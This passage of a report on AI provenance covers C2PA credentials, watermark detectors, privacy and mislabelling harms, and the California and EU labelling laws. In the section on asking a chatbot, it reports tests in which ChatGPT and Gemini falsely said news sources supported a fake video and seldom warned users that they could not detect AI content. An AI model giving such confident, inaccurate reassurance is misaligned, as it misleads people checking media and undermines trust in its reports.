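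More recent evidence suggests that calling a real video fake can now work. In Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), participants watched a genuine video of a politician and then saw either a false deepfake claim or an apology. Those who saw the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability higher. Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming* reports that more than 180 people took part, that the politicians' speech sounded slurred, and that people who saw the denial were more likely to think the video had been manipulated. Without a group that saw no response, it is unclear how much of the difference in leadership ratings arose because the lie helped and how much because the apology, which admits the fault, hurt.

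None of these experiments tested a signed original. The nearest evidence comes from the second of the five American experiments, in which a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim eliminated a small gain in support (0.08 standard deviations). A signed original would give a fact-checker stronger grounds for rejecting the claim that software made the video, but not the complaint that opponents released it unfairly or out of context. The person who recorded the video must also have used a device that signs recordings, kept the original and be willing to publish it. Someone who filmed in secret may not be willing.

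People can also reject genuine videos without a politician prompting them. Wikipedia's article *Liar's dividend* cites New York Times reporting that the spread of AI videos during the 2026 Iran war led people to misidentify real ones as fake, including one from an Israeli leader. A government that signs everything it publishes could answer such doubts quickly, at least for journalists who check. People who distrust that government would find the signature less persuasive, because the government would be vouching for its own video.

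### Disputed recordings in court

A court can make better use of a signed file than a social media user can. It can demand the original, hear from experts and take weeks to decide, so it matters much less whether platforms keep credentials or viewers understand labels. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how defendants at the International Criminal Court might exploit the existence of deepfakes, and notes that a challenge to evidence can have procedural value even if it never persuades the judges. A defendant might gain just by making the prosecution spend time and money on authentication.

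The paper's three hypothetical examples would call for different evidence. In one, a state claims that footage of its soldiers mistreating detainees is fabricated. A valid signature from a secure camera would be strong evidence against that claim, though the court would still have to consider whether the scene was staged or the camera had filmed a screen. In another, a commander claims that somebody cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. A valid signature could show that nobody replaced the soundtrack after recording, but not that the voice came from him rather than a loudspeaker.

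In the remaining example, a militia leader says that a social media video was planted or altered. The platform has probably removed any credential, so investigators would have to find whoever filmed the video and obtain the original. Even an intact signature would identify a device, not the person who uploaded the file. Investigators would still have to rely heavily on witnesses, location analysis and a documented chain of custody.

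War crimes trials often begin years after the events, by which time a credential without a trusted time-stamp may no longer validate. A defence lawyer could also challenge the credential by citing the security flaws that led Golaszewski and colleagues to advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence. A signature is therefore best treated as one piece of evidence that can make a false denial harder to sustain.

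### Help for professional fact-checkers

The usual alternative to a mark is software that classifies images as AI-generated or genuine, and this has become less reliable as generators have improved. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on about 21,700 images from X, half AI-generated and half genuine. The most accurate, GPT-5-mini, was right 69.9 per cent of the time. One specialised detector, RINE, detected 74.7 per cent of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3 per cent of those from late 2025. Some apparent mistakes will be errors in the study's own labels, but these are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

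A watermark detector does not depend on how realistic an image looks. When a suspicious picture comes from a generator that embeds the watermark, the detector is much more useful to a fact-checker than visual clues are.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) demonstrate this on a small scale in *AI Fools Itself*, a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They removed the visible marks from five images made with Google's image generator and asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about them. Gemini, which can check for SynthID, identified all five as AI-generated. Five images are too few to estimate a success rate, and the journalists knew the answers in advance, but a fact-checker could run the same check on a picture in circulation in seconds.

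A positive result still needs checking. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials don't prove that the detector was wrong, and Full Fact called the images only "apparently real", but the case shows why journalists should contact the source before publishing a detector's result. Ordinary viewers can rarely contact the source themselves.

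Public cases in which a publisher settled a dispute by producing a signed original are hard to find. This may be because few disputed pictures have had a credential, or because an editor who resolves a doubt before publication has no reason to announce it. Fact-checkers could measure the benefit by recording, for every image they investigate, whether it had a credential or watermark and whether that changed their conclusion.

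### Asking a chatbot instead

Many people who doubt a video ask a chatbot about it, which is easier than finding a validator. In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl tested how well this worked. They used OpenAI's Sora to make 20 videos that advanced false claims, and showed them to three chatbots with and without Sora's visible watermark. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each version, which gave 40 answers per chatbot with the watermark and 40 without. An answer failed if the chatbot called the video real, denied that AI had made it or declined to say.

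| Chatbot | Failures without the visible watermark | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

The chatbots did much better when they could see the logo, as a person would. Without it, they sometimes gave false reassurance. ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, both said that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. OpenAI confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT could not detect AI content, but ChatGPT warned users of this in only 2.5 per cent of the tests. Gemini gave such a warning about itself in 10 per cent and Grok in 13 per cent.

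NewsGuard's test does not establish whether a chatbot would read a credential, since removing the visible watermark may also have removed the metadata. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick check with the metadata intact. Its reporter used C2PA's verification tool to confirm that a Sora video had a credential from OpenAI, then asked ChatGPT about the credential. ChatGPT wrongly replied that it could find none. This was a single video, and newer models may do better.

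Chatbots' mistakes can also spread to other people. Chrysidis and colleagues found that contributors to Community Notes often link to Grok's replies as evidence. In their image test, the version of Grok they used flagged 52 per cent of the AI images as AI-generated, but also 21 per cent of the genuine ones. At that error rate, someone who wanted to dismiss a genuine photograph would have a fair chance of getting a chatbot to label it AI-generated. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 disputed images are AI-generated, which is close to the ratio of AI to miscaptioned images in their data. Grok would then flag about 105 AI images and 169 genuine ones, so most of the images it flagged would be genuine.

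Chatbot companies could avoid some of these errors by having the chatbot run a validator and a watermark detector before it answers. If neither finds anything, the chatbot should say it cannot tell rather than guess from how the picture looks.

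## Privacy, exclusion and mistaken labels

Provenance records can harm people who have never made a synthetic image. A record can identify a source who wanted to stay anonymous, and a platform can misread a record and label a real photograph as AI-generated. If credentials become common, people may disbelieve honest witnesses who lack them. The argument's sixth premise is that provenance records prevent enough harm to outweigh these harms. Of these, only mistaken labels are well documented so far, though exposing a source could do that person far more damage.

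### How a record can identify a source

In July 2026 the human rights organisation WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which sets out seven scenarios in which credentials endanger people. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one about a documentary maker whose distributors require software that supports C2PA. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it, and by default the software attaches these details to every file she exports. She can turn this off only in an advanced settings panel she has never opened.

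Late in production, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but its provenance metadata includes her name.

She did not use AI, and nobody broke into anything. She sent the file directly, so no platform removed the credential. When platforms strip credentials, they defeat AI disclosure on social media, but they also protect people who don't know what their files contain. If platforms start to keep credentials, as the third premise requires, those people will lose this accidental protection.

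Leaving the creator's name out of the metadata may not be enough to protect their privacy. WITNESS warns that locations, times and device details that aren't sensitive in a single file can reveal a pattern across many. A state could collect the manifests from an activist photographer's files and map months of the photographer's movements.

A human rights organisation might remove its staff's details from footage of a conflict zone, but the credential could still identify the software that signed it. If the organisation has used the same software for videos published under its own name, a hostile government could match them. The danger depends on how many other people in the area use the software. Suppose it has 20,000 users worldwide, but only 15 were in the conflict zone that month, and 12 of them worked for the organisation. If each was equally likely to have shot the footage, there is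 an 80 per cent chance that it came from the organisation.

Ordinary Exif data already poses some of this risk, since it can also reveal a location. But anyone can type a name into unsigned metadata, so a person named there can plausibly deny involvement, whereas a signed statement of identity is much harder to deny. Masnick notes in the Techdirt article that checking a file's provenance can also expose viewers, by leaving their IP address, their location and the time of the check in another company's log.

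### What creators can leave out

According to C2PA (2024), no step in its standard requires sensitive information, and since version 2.0 the assertions C2PA controls cannot contain explicit personal information. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, maintains the extension that adds a name. In their September 2025 review for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, Kaye and Dixon list the kinds of identity the extension can use, including driving licences, professional credentials and social media accounts.

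Under C2PA's design guidance, companies should get a creator's clear consent before a product starts collecting data. But C2PA cannot make companies follow its privacy advice, as Kaye and Dixon point out. The documentary maker's software could therefore use the standard's format correctly without following the guidance meant to protect her.

Redaction can remove a location or other assertion, but the record of the removal may show what kind of information is missing. Nobody can redact the list of edits, because C2PA considers it essential to the file's history. C2PA also warns in its harms modelling, a study of how the standard could hurt people, that redacted information may remain accessible. If a repository holds an earlier manifest, a watermark or fingerprint meant to help recover lost metadata can also lead a viewer to the deleted details.

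Redaction doesn't hide the signing certificate either. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) explains that anyone can link two files signed with the same certificate, even if the certificate contains no name. Google avoids this on the Pixel 10 by using a new certificate for each picture. Viewers then can't link the pictures through their certificates, but the issuer can still recognise every certificate it issued.

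Paquin built prototypes of two methods that would hide the signer from the issuer as well. One uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that the file was signed with a trusted certificate without revealing which one. A news agency could use tools like these to show that a picture came from one of its photographers, yet be unable to tell a government which one. Today's validators would need to be modified to read such proofs.

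The documentary maker's software wrote her name into the file, and better cryptography would not have helped her. She had little choice about using the software, since she could have lost the distribution deal if she refused. Governments could apply the same pressure. WITNESS points out that, without changing the specification, a state could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials.

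C2PA's deployment guidance advises buyers to ask whether a product attaches credentials automatically. This makes sense for a government agency that wants to mark all its AI-generated images, because staff will forget to turn on a setting. But automatic signing is dangerous if it includes the user's name. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) proposes that records focus on how someone made a file, not who made it. A product could record AI use automatically and add a name only when the user asks. This rule would have protected the documentary maker, but not the organisation in the conflict zone, because its software identified it.

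### When people expect credentials

*Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (Castellanos and Santos, November 2026) states that most content still carries no provenance. While that is so, a missing record gives viewers almost no reason to doubt a picture. As more genuine pictures carry credentials, viewers become more likely to doubt genuine pictures that lack them, so this danger would be greatest if the technology succeeded.

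People may discredit legitimate media because it has no credential, a harm that C2PA (2024) calls "implied falsehood". The public may also come to trust large news organisations that can afford the technology more than small ones that can't. C2PA rated both harms "High" on all five of its scales: severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and unequal effects on vulnerable groups.

People with old phones may be unable to sign their pictures, and C2PA expects its tools will not run in pirated software. Others, such as witnesses who fear arrest, could sign but have good reason not to.

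Version 2.0 of the C2PA standard removed people's identities from the core standard, partly to protect those people. Before then, a program could sign on behalf of a person or organisation without being on a trust list. A program now signs only for itself and needs a certificate from a listed authority. C2PA concedes that this may make signing harder for individuals and small organisations, which would include community newspapers.

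Companies can add further barriers. Kaye and Dixon describe one early adopter that displays a credential only if a listed authority issued the signer's certificate, and a camera maker that planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets under a separate licence. An electoral researcher who had used C2PA on an observation mission told them that the warnings of "unknown" origin caused by unlisted certificates would confuse people and create distrust.

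The experiment by Feng and colleagues gives some support to this fear. In a mock social media feed, incomplete or invalid records made participants trust honest media less. But these records were faulty rather than missing, and there seems to be no experiment on whether people disbelieve genuine pictures without credentials once most other pictures have them.

C2PA's harms modelling suggests that judges and jurors might demand more forensic proof, so witnesses would have to authenticate their videos more often. WITNESS fears that courts could dismiss evidence of human rights violations because it lacks cryptographic metadata. Neither organisation cites a case where this has happened.

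Platforms could disadvantage people without credentials even if viewers ignored credentials. Paquin imagines that platforms may soon flag or prioritise files with a verified origin, and compares this to the web's move from HTTP to HTTPS. But a website's owner can usually add a certificate to an existing site, while a witness with an old phone may have to buy a new phone to add credentials.

C2PA's main reply is that its standard is open and voluntary, and that viewers should not dismiss content for lacking a credential. Its later advice to treat such content "cautiously" weakens that reply. In 2024 it also promised guidance on simpler versions for older devices and said platforms should consider who has access to the tools when ranking content.

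Unequal access isn't a sufficient reason to withhold signing from everyone. If one witness can use a signed video to defeat a false denial, another witness without a signing phone is no worse off, as long as audiences and courts don't start to demand signatures. The harm from exclusion therefore depends mostly on how audiences and courts treat unsigned media.

### Real photographs with AI labels

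Meta began putting "Made with AI" labels on pictures in May 2024, relying on what it called industry-standard signals. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) showed an Istanbul street scene that was labeled after someone removed a speck of dust with Photoshop's Generative Fill, an AI tool. The photographer Peter Yan asked the head of Instagram why a picture of Mount Fuji had the label. Mezha.Media reported that the label had also appeared on a photograph of the Kolkata Knight Riders, an Indian cricket team, and on one by the former White House photographer Pete Souza, who suspected that a change to Photoshop's crop tool had triggered it.

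In June 2024, PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* tested which Photoshop tools triggered Instagram's AI label and found that a minor adjustment with an AI tool could be enough. Meta later acknowledged the problem and explained that retouching tools had added the signals its system detected, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*.

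Meta then changed the label to "AI info", which covers content made or edited with AI, as it explains in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* questioned whether this was any better for photographers. Unlike the old label, the new one is accurate for a retouched photograph, but it applies equally to a wholly synthetic one. Viewers have to tap the label to tell the two apart, and hardly anyone does.

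The metadata in the Istanbul photograph was probably correct, since somebody had used an AI tool on the image. Meta mistakenly treated any use of AI as if AI had made the whole picture, although C2PA's source types distinguish the two. The 2024 cases may not have involved signed credentials, because Instagram appears to have relied on unsigned metadata even in 2026. These cases are better evidence about how platforms use provenance information than about C2PA.

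Labels can mislead viewers even when platforms read the metadata accurately. Suppose that 1,000 pictures carry a correct record of AI use, and that 700 of them are photographs with small AI repairs. A platform that reads every record correctly and labels all the pictures "Made with AI" will mislead viewers about those 700. The share of such photographs will probably rise as AI tools become a normal part of photo editing. An attacker can also cause the same mistake deliberately through a reversal attack.

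Mistakes continued after Meta changed the label's wording, as the 2026 complaints about photographs edited with Canva show. A wrong label used to hurt mainly a photographer's credibility, but under Meta's December 2026 rules, a photographer can also lose recommendations because of a false detection.

An accurate label can still be unfair to the person it describes. Masnick objects that "some AI was used on this" groups people who use AI for legitimate reasons, including some disabled people and non-native English speakers, with deceivers. He was writing about watermarks in text, but the objection applies equally to video. A man who has lost his voice might narrate a film with a synthetic one, and a charity might use AI to dub an interview into another language. Both could get the same label as a forged confession, even though neither is deceiving anyone about what happened.

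Viewers may still want to know that a voice is synthetic, so a more specific label is probably the best option. C2PA can record that someone translated a file, and a platform could show "AI-translated audio" instead of "AI info". Altay and Gilardi's findings on headlines suggest that the extra words would be worth the space.

### How often the harms occur

Most of the problems come from how companies choose to use the standard, though the standard leaves some of those choices open and creates a few of the problems itself.

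| Cost | Part due to the standard | Part due to deployment | Evidence of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Traceable certificates, edits that nobody can redact | Default settings, distributors' or governments' demands | Realistic scenarios, but no known count |
| Exclusion | Certificates from listed authorities | Support limited to new devices, suspicion of unsigned media | Some experimental support, but no measure of harm |
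| Mislabelling | Little, since it can distinguish editing from generation | One label for every use of AI | Named cases, but no published error rate |

C2PA's ratings do not fill these gaps, because its "frequency" scale records the judgement of an internal task force rather than a count of cases. The task force drew on consultations by WITNESS, a C2PA member, so the two organisations' agreement about the risks is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. WITNESS says in *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) that about thirty experts reviewed its surveillance report. Their review makes the scenarios more credible, but it can't show how often they occur.

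There seems to be no public case of a Content Credential exposing a confidential source. This is only mildly reassuring, because few cameras and phones sign their pictures. A source might also never learn what exposed them, and a security service would have no reason to reveal it. Even rare exposures could matter, because an exposed source may go to prison, while a photographer can usually recover from a wrong label.

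Privacy loss, exclusion and mistaken labels are bigger problems for some uses of provenance metadata than for others. A generator can label an image as AI-made without naming the user or recording where they live. Protecting privacy is harder with signed capture, because the time, place and device that help prove where a picture came from can also help identify the person who took it.

Researchers could measure part of the exposure risk by collecting public files with credentials and counting how many contain a name, a precise location or a reused certificate. To help measure mistaken labels, platforms could publish how many creators appeal their labels and how many of them win.

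## What labelling laws require and what early compliance shows

Two of the argument's premises were especially weak when adoption was voluntary. Many small generators and most phones attach no record, and platforms discard or ignore many of the records that exist. Since August 2026, laws in California and the EU have required companies to do some of what had been voluntary. These laws will probably lead companies to mark more AI content, and California's may make platforms show the marks, but they can do much less about people who choose tools that help them avoid being caught.

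### Five duties

A labelling law can impose five separate duties, and each addresses a different weakness.

| Duty | Weakness it addresses | California | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI content | Generators that attach nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Offer a public detector | Marks that outsiders cannot read | Yes | Only through a voluntary code |
| Preserve provenance data | Platforms that strip it | From 2027 | No |
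| Show the origin to viewers | Platforms that ignore the data | Large platforms, from 2027 | Organisations that publish deepfakes |
| Build records into cameras and phones | Genuine pictures without a record | From 2028 | No |

Marking achieves little without the other duties. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a company can comply fully with the EU's marking rule even though someone who receives an AI-generated picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

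### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has amended it three times since. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a plan to label all AI content "fake", label much real content "real", and display the labels prominently. Provenance data cannot fully support these labels, since a camera's record cannot prove that a scene was real, and the legal duties are more modest than the labels suggest.

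| Who must comply | From | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of generators | 2 August 2026 | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users at first, no minimum since 30 September 2026 |
| Sites that offer AI models for download | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Large online platforms | 1 January 2027 | Over 2 million unique monthly users |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | 1 January 2028 | Devices first produced for sale in California from that date |

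Makers of generators must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure must identify the company and the system, give the time and date, include a unique identifier, and state whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. The Act requires compatibility with widely recognised industry standards, though it does not name C2PA. To satisfy the durability requirement, a cautious company will probably combine a Content Credential with a watermark, as OpenAI and Google already do.

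SB 1000, an amendment that took effect on 30 September 2026, set the current version of these duties. According to the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026), it removed the user threshold, so the Act now covers any generator that is publicly accessible in California. This closes a gap, since small apps in the 2025 survey were much less likely than large companies to mark their images.

SB 1000 also exempts minor changes, such as cropping, resizing and colour adjustment, from the marking duty. The listed exemptions don't include removing a speck of dust with a generative tool, so the photograph of the Istanbul street scene could still get an AI mark.

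Companies also had to offer users a visible label until September, when SB 1000 removed that requirement. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect. Experiments on implied authenticity give this concern some support. But until the platform duties begin in January, the Act requires almost nothing that an ordinary viewer would notice.

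Companies must also provide a free verification tool that accepts uploads or links and that other software can call. They can restrict access to prevent misuse, such as oracle attacks on a watermark. Since September, a company has also been able to comply by sending its users to someone else's tool, if that tool can read the company's marks. If many companies do this, a person checking a suspicious picture will have fewer tools to try.

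The platform duties could change more of what people see. From January 2027, social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines above the threshold must check the content they distribute for provenance data. They must tell users whether the data identifies the content as AI-made or camera-captured, and let users inspect it. They must not knowingly remove it. AB 2713, a second amendment signed on 30 September, extended that ban to files people download, according to CalMatters. A fake flood picture saved from LinkedIn should then still have its provenance data when someone posts it on Pinterest.

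Platforms may dispute how far this duty goes, because the ban on stripping applies only "to the extent technically feasible". Signing a new manifest for every resized copy would be possible but expensive. The duty also covers only data that follows widely adopted specifications from a standards body, so a platform may be free to ignore another company's private watermark.

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires new cameras and phones to embed a hidden disclosure by default, giving the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date. Phones people already own are exempt. The bill does not explicitly require devices to sign this information or make it hard to remove. Ordinary Exif data can already hold most of it, so a manufacturer might argue that unsigned metadata is enough. If courts agree, the rule would add little evidence that a picture came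 from a camera.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that failed to offer a detector for a year could owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. The total could be far higher if a court counted each unmarked picture as a violation. Only the state attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for these penalties. The Act gives private individuals no right to do so, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

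### Article 50 and the EU code of practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that deployers must clearly label deepfakes and AI-written text published on matters of public interest. Hidden marks do not satisfy the deployer's duty. Rijo's *AI disclosure label* (2026) cites an Austrian advertising industry guide, which concludes that neither C2PA metadata nor a SynthID watermark counts as the visible label an advertisement needs.

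Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but a later regulation gave generators already on the EU market until 2 December to start marking. Most popular generators had that extra time, so as of early December the marking duty has applied to them for only a few days. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's global annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 per cent would be €300 million, a much stronger incentive than California's daily penalty.

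The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply. The first section covers marking and detection by providers, and the second covers labelling by deployers. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the first section and 219 to the second. These came from 266 organisations in total, so 56 had signed both.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI content the code covers. The provider section's signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. The open-weight developer Black Forest Labs has signed too. Adobe, Midjourney, xAI and TikTok are not on the list. They must still obey Article 50, but regulators will assess signatories mainly on whether they follow the code, which gives signatories more certainty about what compliance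 requires.

WITNESS, which contributed to the groups that drafted the code, welcomed the new rules but complained that the most meaningful safeguards remained optional. Tech Policy Press criticised the unclear boundary between "standard editing", which is exempt, and a "substantial semantic alteration", which a company must mark. Depending on how strictly the boundary is read, lightly retouched photographs could need AI marks, or edits that change what a picture appears to show could be exempt.

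Article 50 also does not require social networks to preserve a generator's mark or show it to users. A company can therefore attach a Content Credential to a picture as the law intends, and a platform can still remove it when the picture is first uploaded. The code encourages better detectors, but a viewer would still have to suspect the picture and look for a detector.

### Rules elsewhere

China required labels a year before the EU did, and India followed with its own rules in early 2026. Rijo describes both.

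| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies | The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| Timing | Issued in March 2025, in force since 1 September 2025 | Draft in October 2025, final rules notified in February 2026 |
| Labels | Visible labels and metadata on AI images, audio and video | Visible labels for at least some content; the draft proposed covering 10 per cent of a picture |

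China requires both a visible notice for viewers and metadata that platforms can read. The notice remains when software drops the metadata, unless someone crops it out or paints over it.

Utah already has provenance rules similar to California's, Washington's take effect in February 2027, and Connecticut has also passed a law to preserve provenance data, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026). The United States has no federal standard. Bloomberg Law also reported that the Trump administration, which opposes state regulation of AI development, might challenge California's law in court.

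### The test of thirteen companies' detectors

The best early evidence on compliance comes from a test that Indicator published on 12 August 2026, ten days after the Californian and EU duties began. Indicator and WITNESS chose 13 companies whose services exceeded California's original threshold of a million monthly users by at least one of two web traffic estimates. They were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, xAI, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. The testers left out Anthropic because it does not generate photorealistic images or video.

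Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that correctly identified every image made with its own company's tool. The investigation included 243 tests.

The missing detectors are the clearer failure, because California's law already applied to companies of this size. Indicator wrote that the seven seemed to be breaching current legal obligations. The case under EU law is weaker, because companies still had almost four months to bring existing generators into compliance, and only those that signed the code had promised to build a detector. Some of the seven may since have complied with California's law by directing users to another company's tool, which SB 1000 allowed from September.

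The detectors' errors are harder to interpret, because a perfect score is hard to achieve. If the testers divided the 243 tests evenly, each detector had about 40. A detector that recognised 98 per cent of its company's images would have a 45 per cent chance of getting all 40 right (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). Indicator also wrote in its headline that it had "fooled" the other five detectors, so the testers had probably altered some of the images. The errors show that a clean result from most of these detectors does not prove that a picture came from somewhere else, but they do not show that the detectors usually fail.

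A detector can also be accurate but not accept every type of media the law covers. The EBU noted after the summer that OpenAI's tool accepted images and audio but not video, although California's requirement covers all three.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 13-company test. Google has since opened its detector to the public and extended it to several other companies' images, so a repeat would probably find better coverage. Progress on text has been slower. On 2 December, the day the EU's grace period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, told Byrne he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools.

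### What mandates can achieve

One argument for mandates is that, without them, a company that marks its images may lose customers to one that does not, especially customers who want to pass the images off as photographs. If the law requires every company to add a mark, compliant companies do not lose business by doing so. The number of AI services that began attaching Content Credentials in or after August 2026 suggests that legal pressure works on established companies.

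Mandates can also increase both marking and labelling, which matters because a label appears only if an image carries a mark and the platform shows it. Suppose people post 1,000 misleading AI images, 600 from companies that will obey the law and 400 from tools that never add a mark. Before any mandate, half of the 600 carry a mark, and platforms label a third of those, or 100 images. If a marking duty raised the marked share to 90 per cent, platforms would label 180 images. If a platform duty instead raised the labelled share to 90 per cent, they would label 270. With both duties, they would label 486.

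| Duties in force | Images with a mark | Images with a label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 |
| Marking only | 540 | 180 |
| Platforms only | 300 | 270 |
| Both | 540 | 486 |

In this example, the marking duty adds 80 labels on its own and 216 if platforms already have to show the marks. This is a reason to expect more from California's approach than from Article 50, at least after January 2027.

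More complete labelling could also reduce the side effect that labels have on unlabelled images. In the German experiment on implied authenticity, labels made misleading AI images more convincing on average if a platform labelled fewer than about 17 per cent of them. The labelled share in the example is below that level without mandates, at 10 per cent, but rises to 49 per cent with both duties. The 17 per cent estimate comes from one experiment and is based on an average effect, so the 400 unmarked fakes could become more convincing while the labelled ones become less so.

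The main objection to mandates is that those 400 images go unlabelled. They include images from open-weight models that people run at home, from foreign apps that ignore the law, and from generators designed for deception. If the makers of another 100 misleading images switch to such tools to avoid a label, the number of labelled images falls from 486 to 405. People determined to deceive are the most likely to switch, so the number of labelled images could rise sharply while the most harmful fakes remain unlabelled.

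California tries to regulate open models through the sites that distribute them. From 2027, a site must not knowingly offer a model that does not add the required disclosure, which could change what Hugging Face makes available. If California accepts a watermark added by the software around the model, which users can leave out, the rule will mainly affect people who keep the default settings. If it requires the model itself to add a lasting mark, sites may have to withdraw many open image models, though copies would still circulate abroad.

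Watermarks can be hard to check even when companies add them to an open model's output. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines 100 companies that offer the same open model and each watermark its output with a different key. Someone who finds a suspicious picture would have to try 100 detectors. The companies could solve this by sharing a detector or a common record format, but neither law requires them to agree on one detector.

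The EU's visible-label duty has a similar gap because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake flood picture and posts it as a private individual does not have to label it. A fraudster may well count as a deployer, but is unlikely to comply with a labelling rule while committing a more serious offence.

Supporters of mandates accept some of this. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, concedes that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud, and presents the law as another tool for voters and journalists. That aim is defensible but narrower than the one in the legislature's findings, which call consumers' ability to verify where content came from "paramount" for combating misinformation, fraud and extortion.

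### Measuring harm as well as compliance

Regulators can measure compliance by counting marks, detectors and labels. To find out whether the laws reduce harm, they would need to know how many people saw a misleading image before it had a label, how many shared it, and how many still believed it afterwards. For fake receipts and other fraudulent documents, they would need figures on attempted fraud and money lost.

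Researchers could collect some of this evidence when California's platform duties start in January 2027. They could compare misleading AI images, which should get more labels, with genuine photographs that have false captions, which an AI label cannot expose. Suppose views of the typical misleading AI image fall from 100,000 to 70,000 after January, while views of the typical miscaptioned photograph fall from 100,000 to 90,000. Whatever reduced views of the photographs probably affected the AI images too, so the new duties might account for about 20,000 of the 30,000 lost views.

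Other changes could spoil this comparison. Meta began restricting recommendations of unlabelled AI posts in December 2026, just before California's duties start, so a fall on Instagram could result from either change. Comparing California with other states may not help, because platforms could show the same labels nationwide. A platform could get a clearer answer by introducing the new labels in random order across countries that do not require them.

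Researchers would also need to check whether deceivers are switching tools. If the share of known AI fakes with a credential or watermark falls while the total number of fakes stays the same, people are probably moving to generators that don't mark their output. If the number of fakes from generators that do mark their output falls and other fakes don't replace them, the labelling duty may be deterring people from making fakes. California's Act requires companies to collect feedback on their verification tools but does not require platforms to publish the figures on views and sharing that these studies would need.
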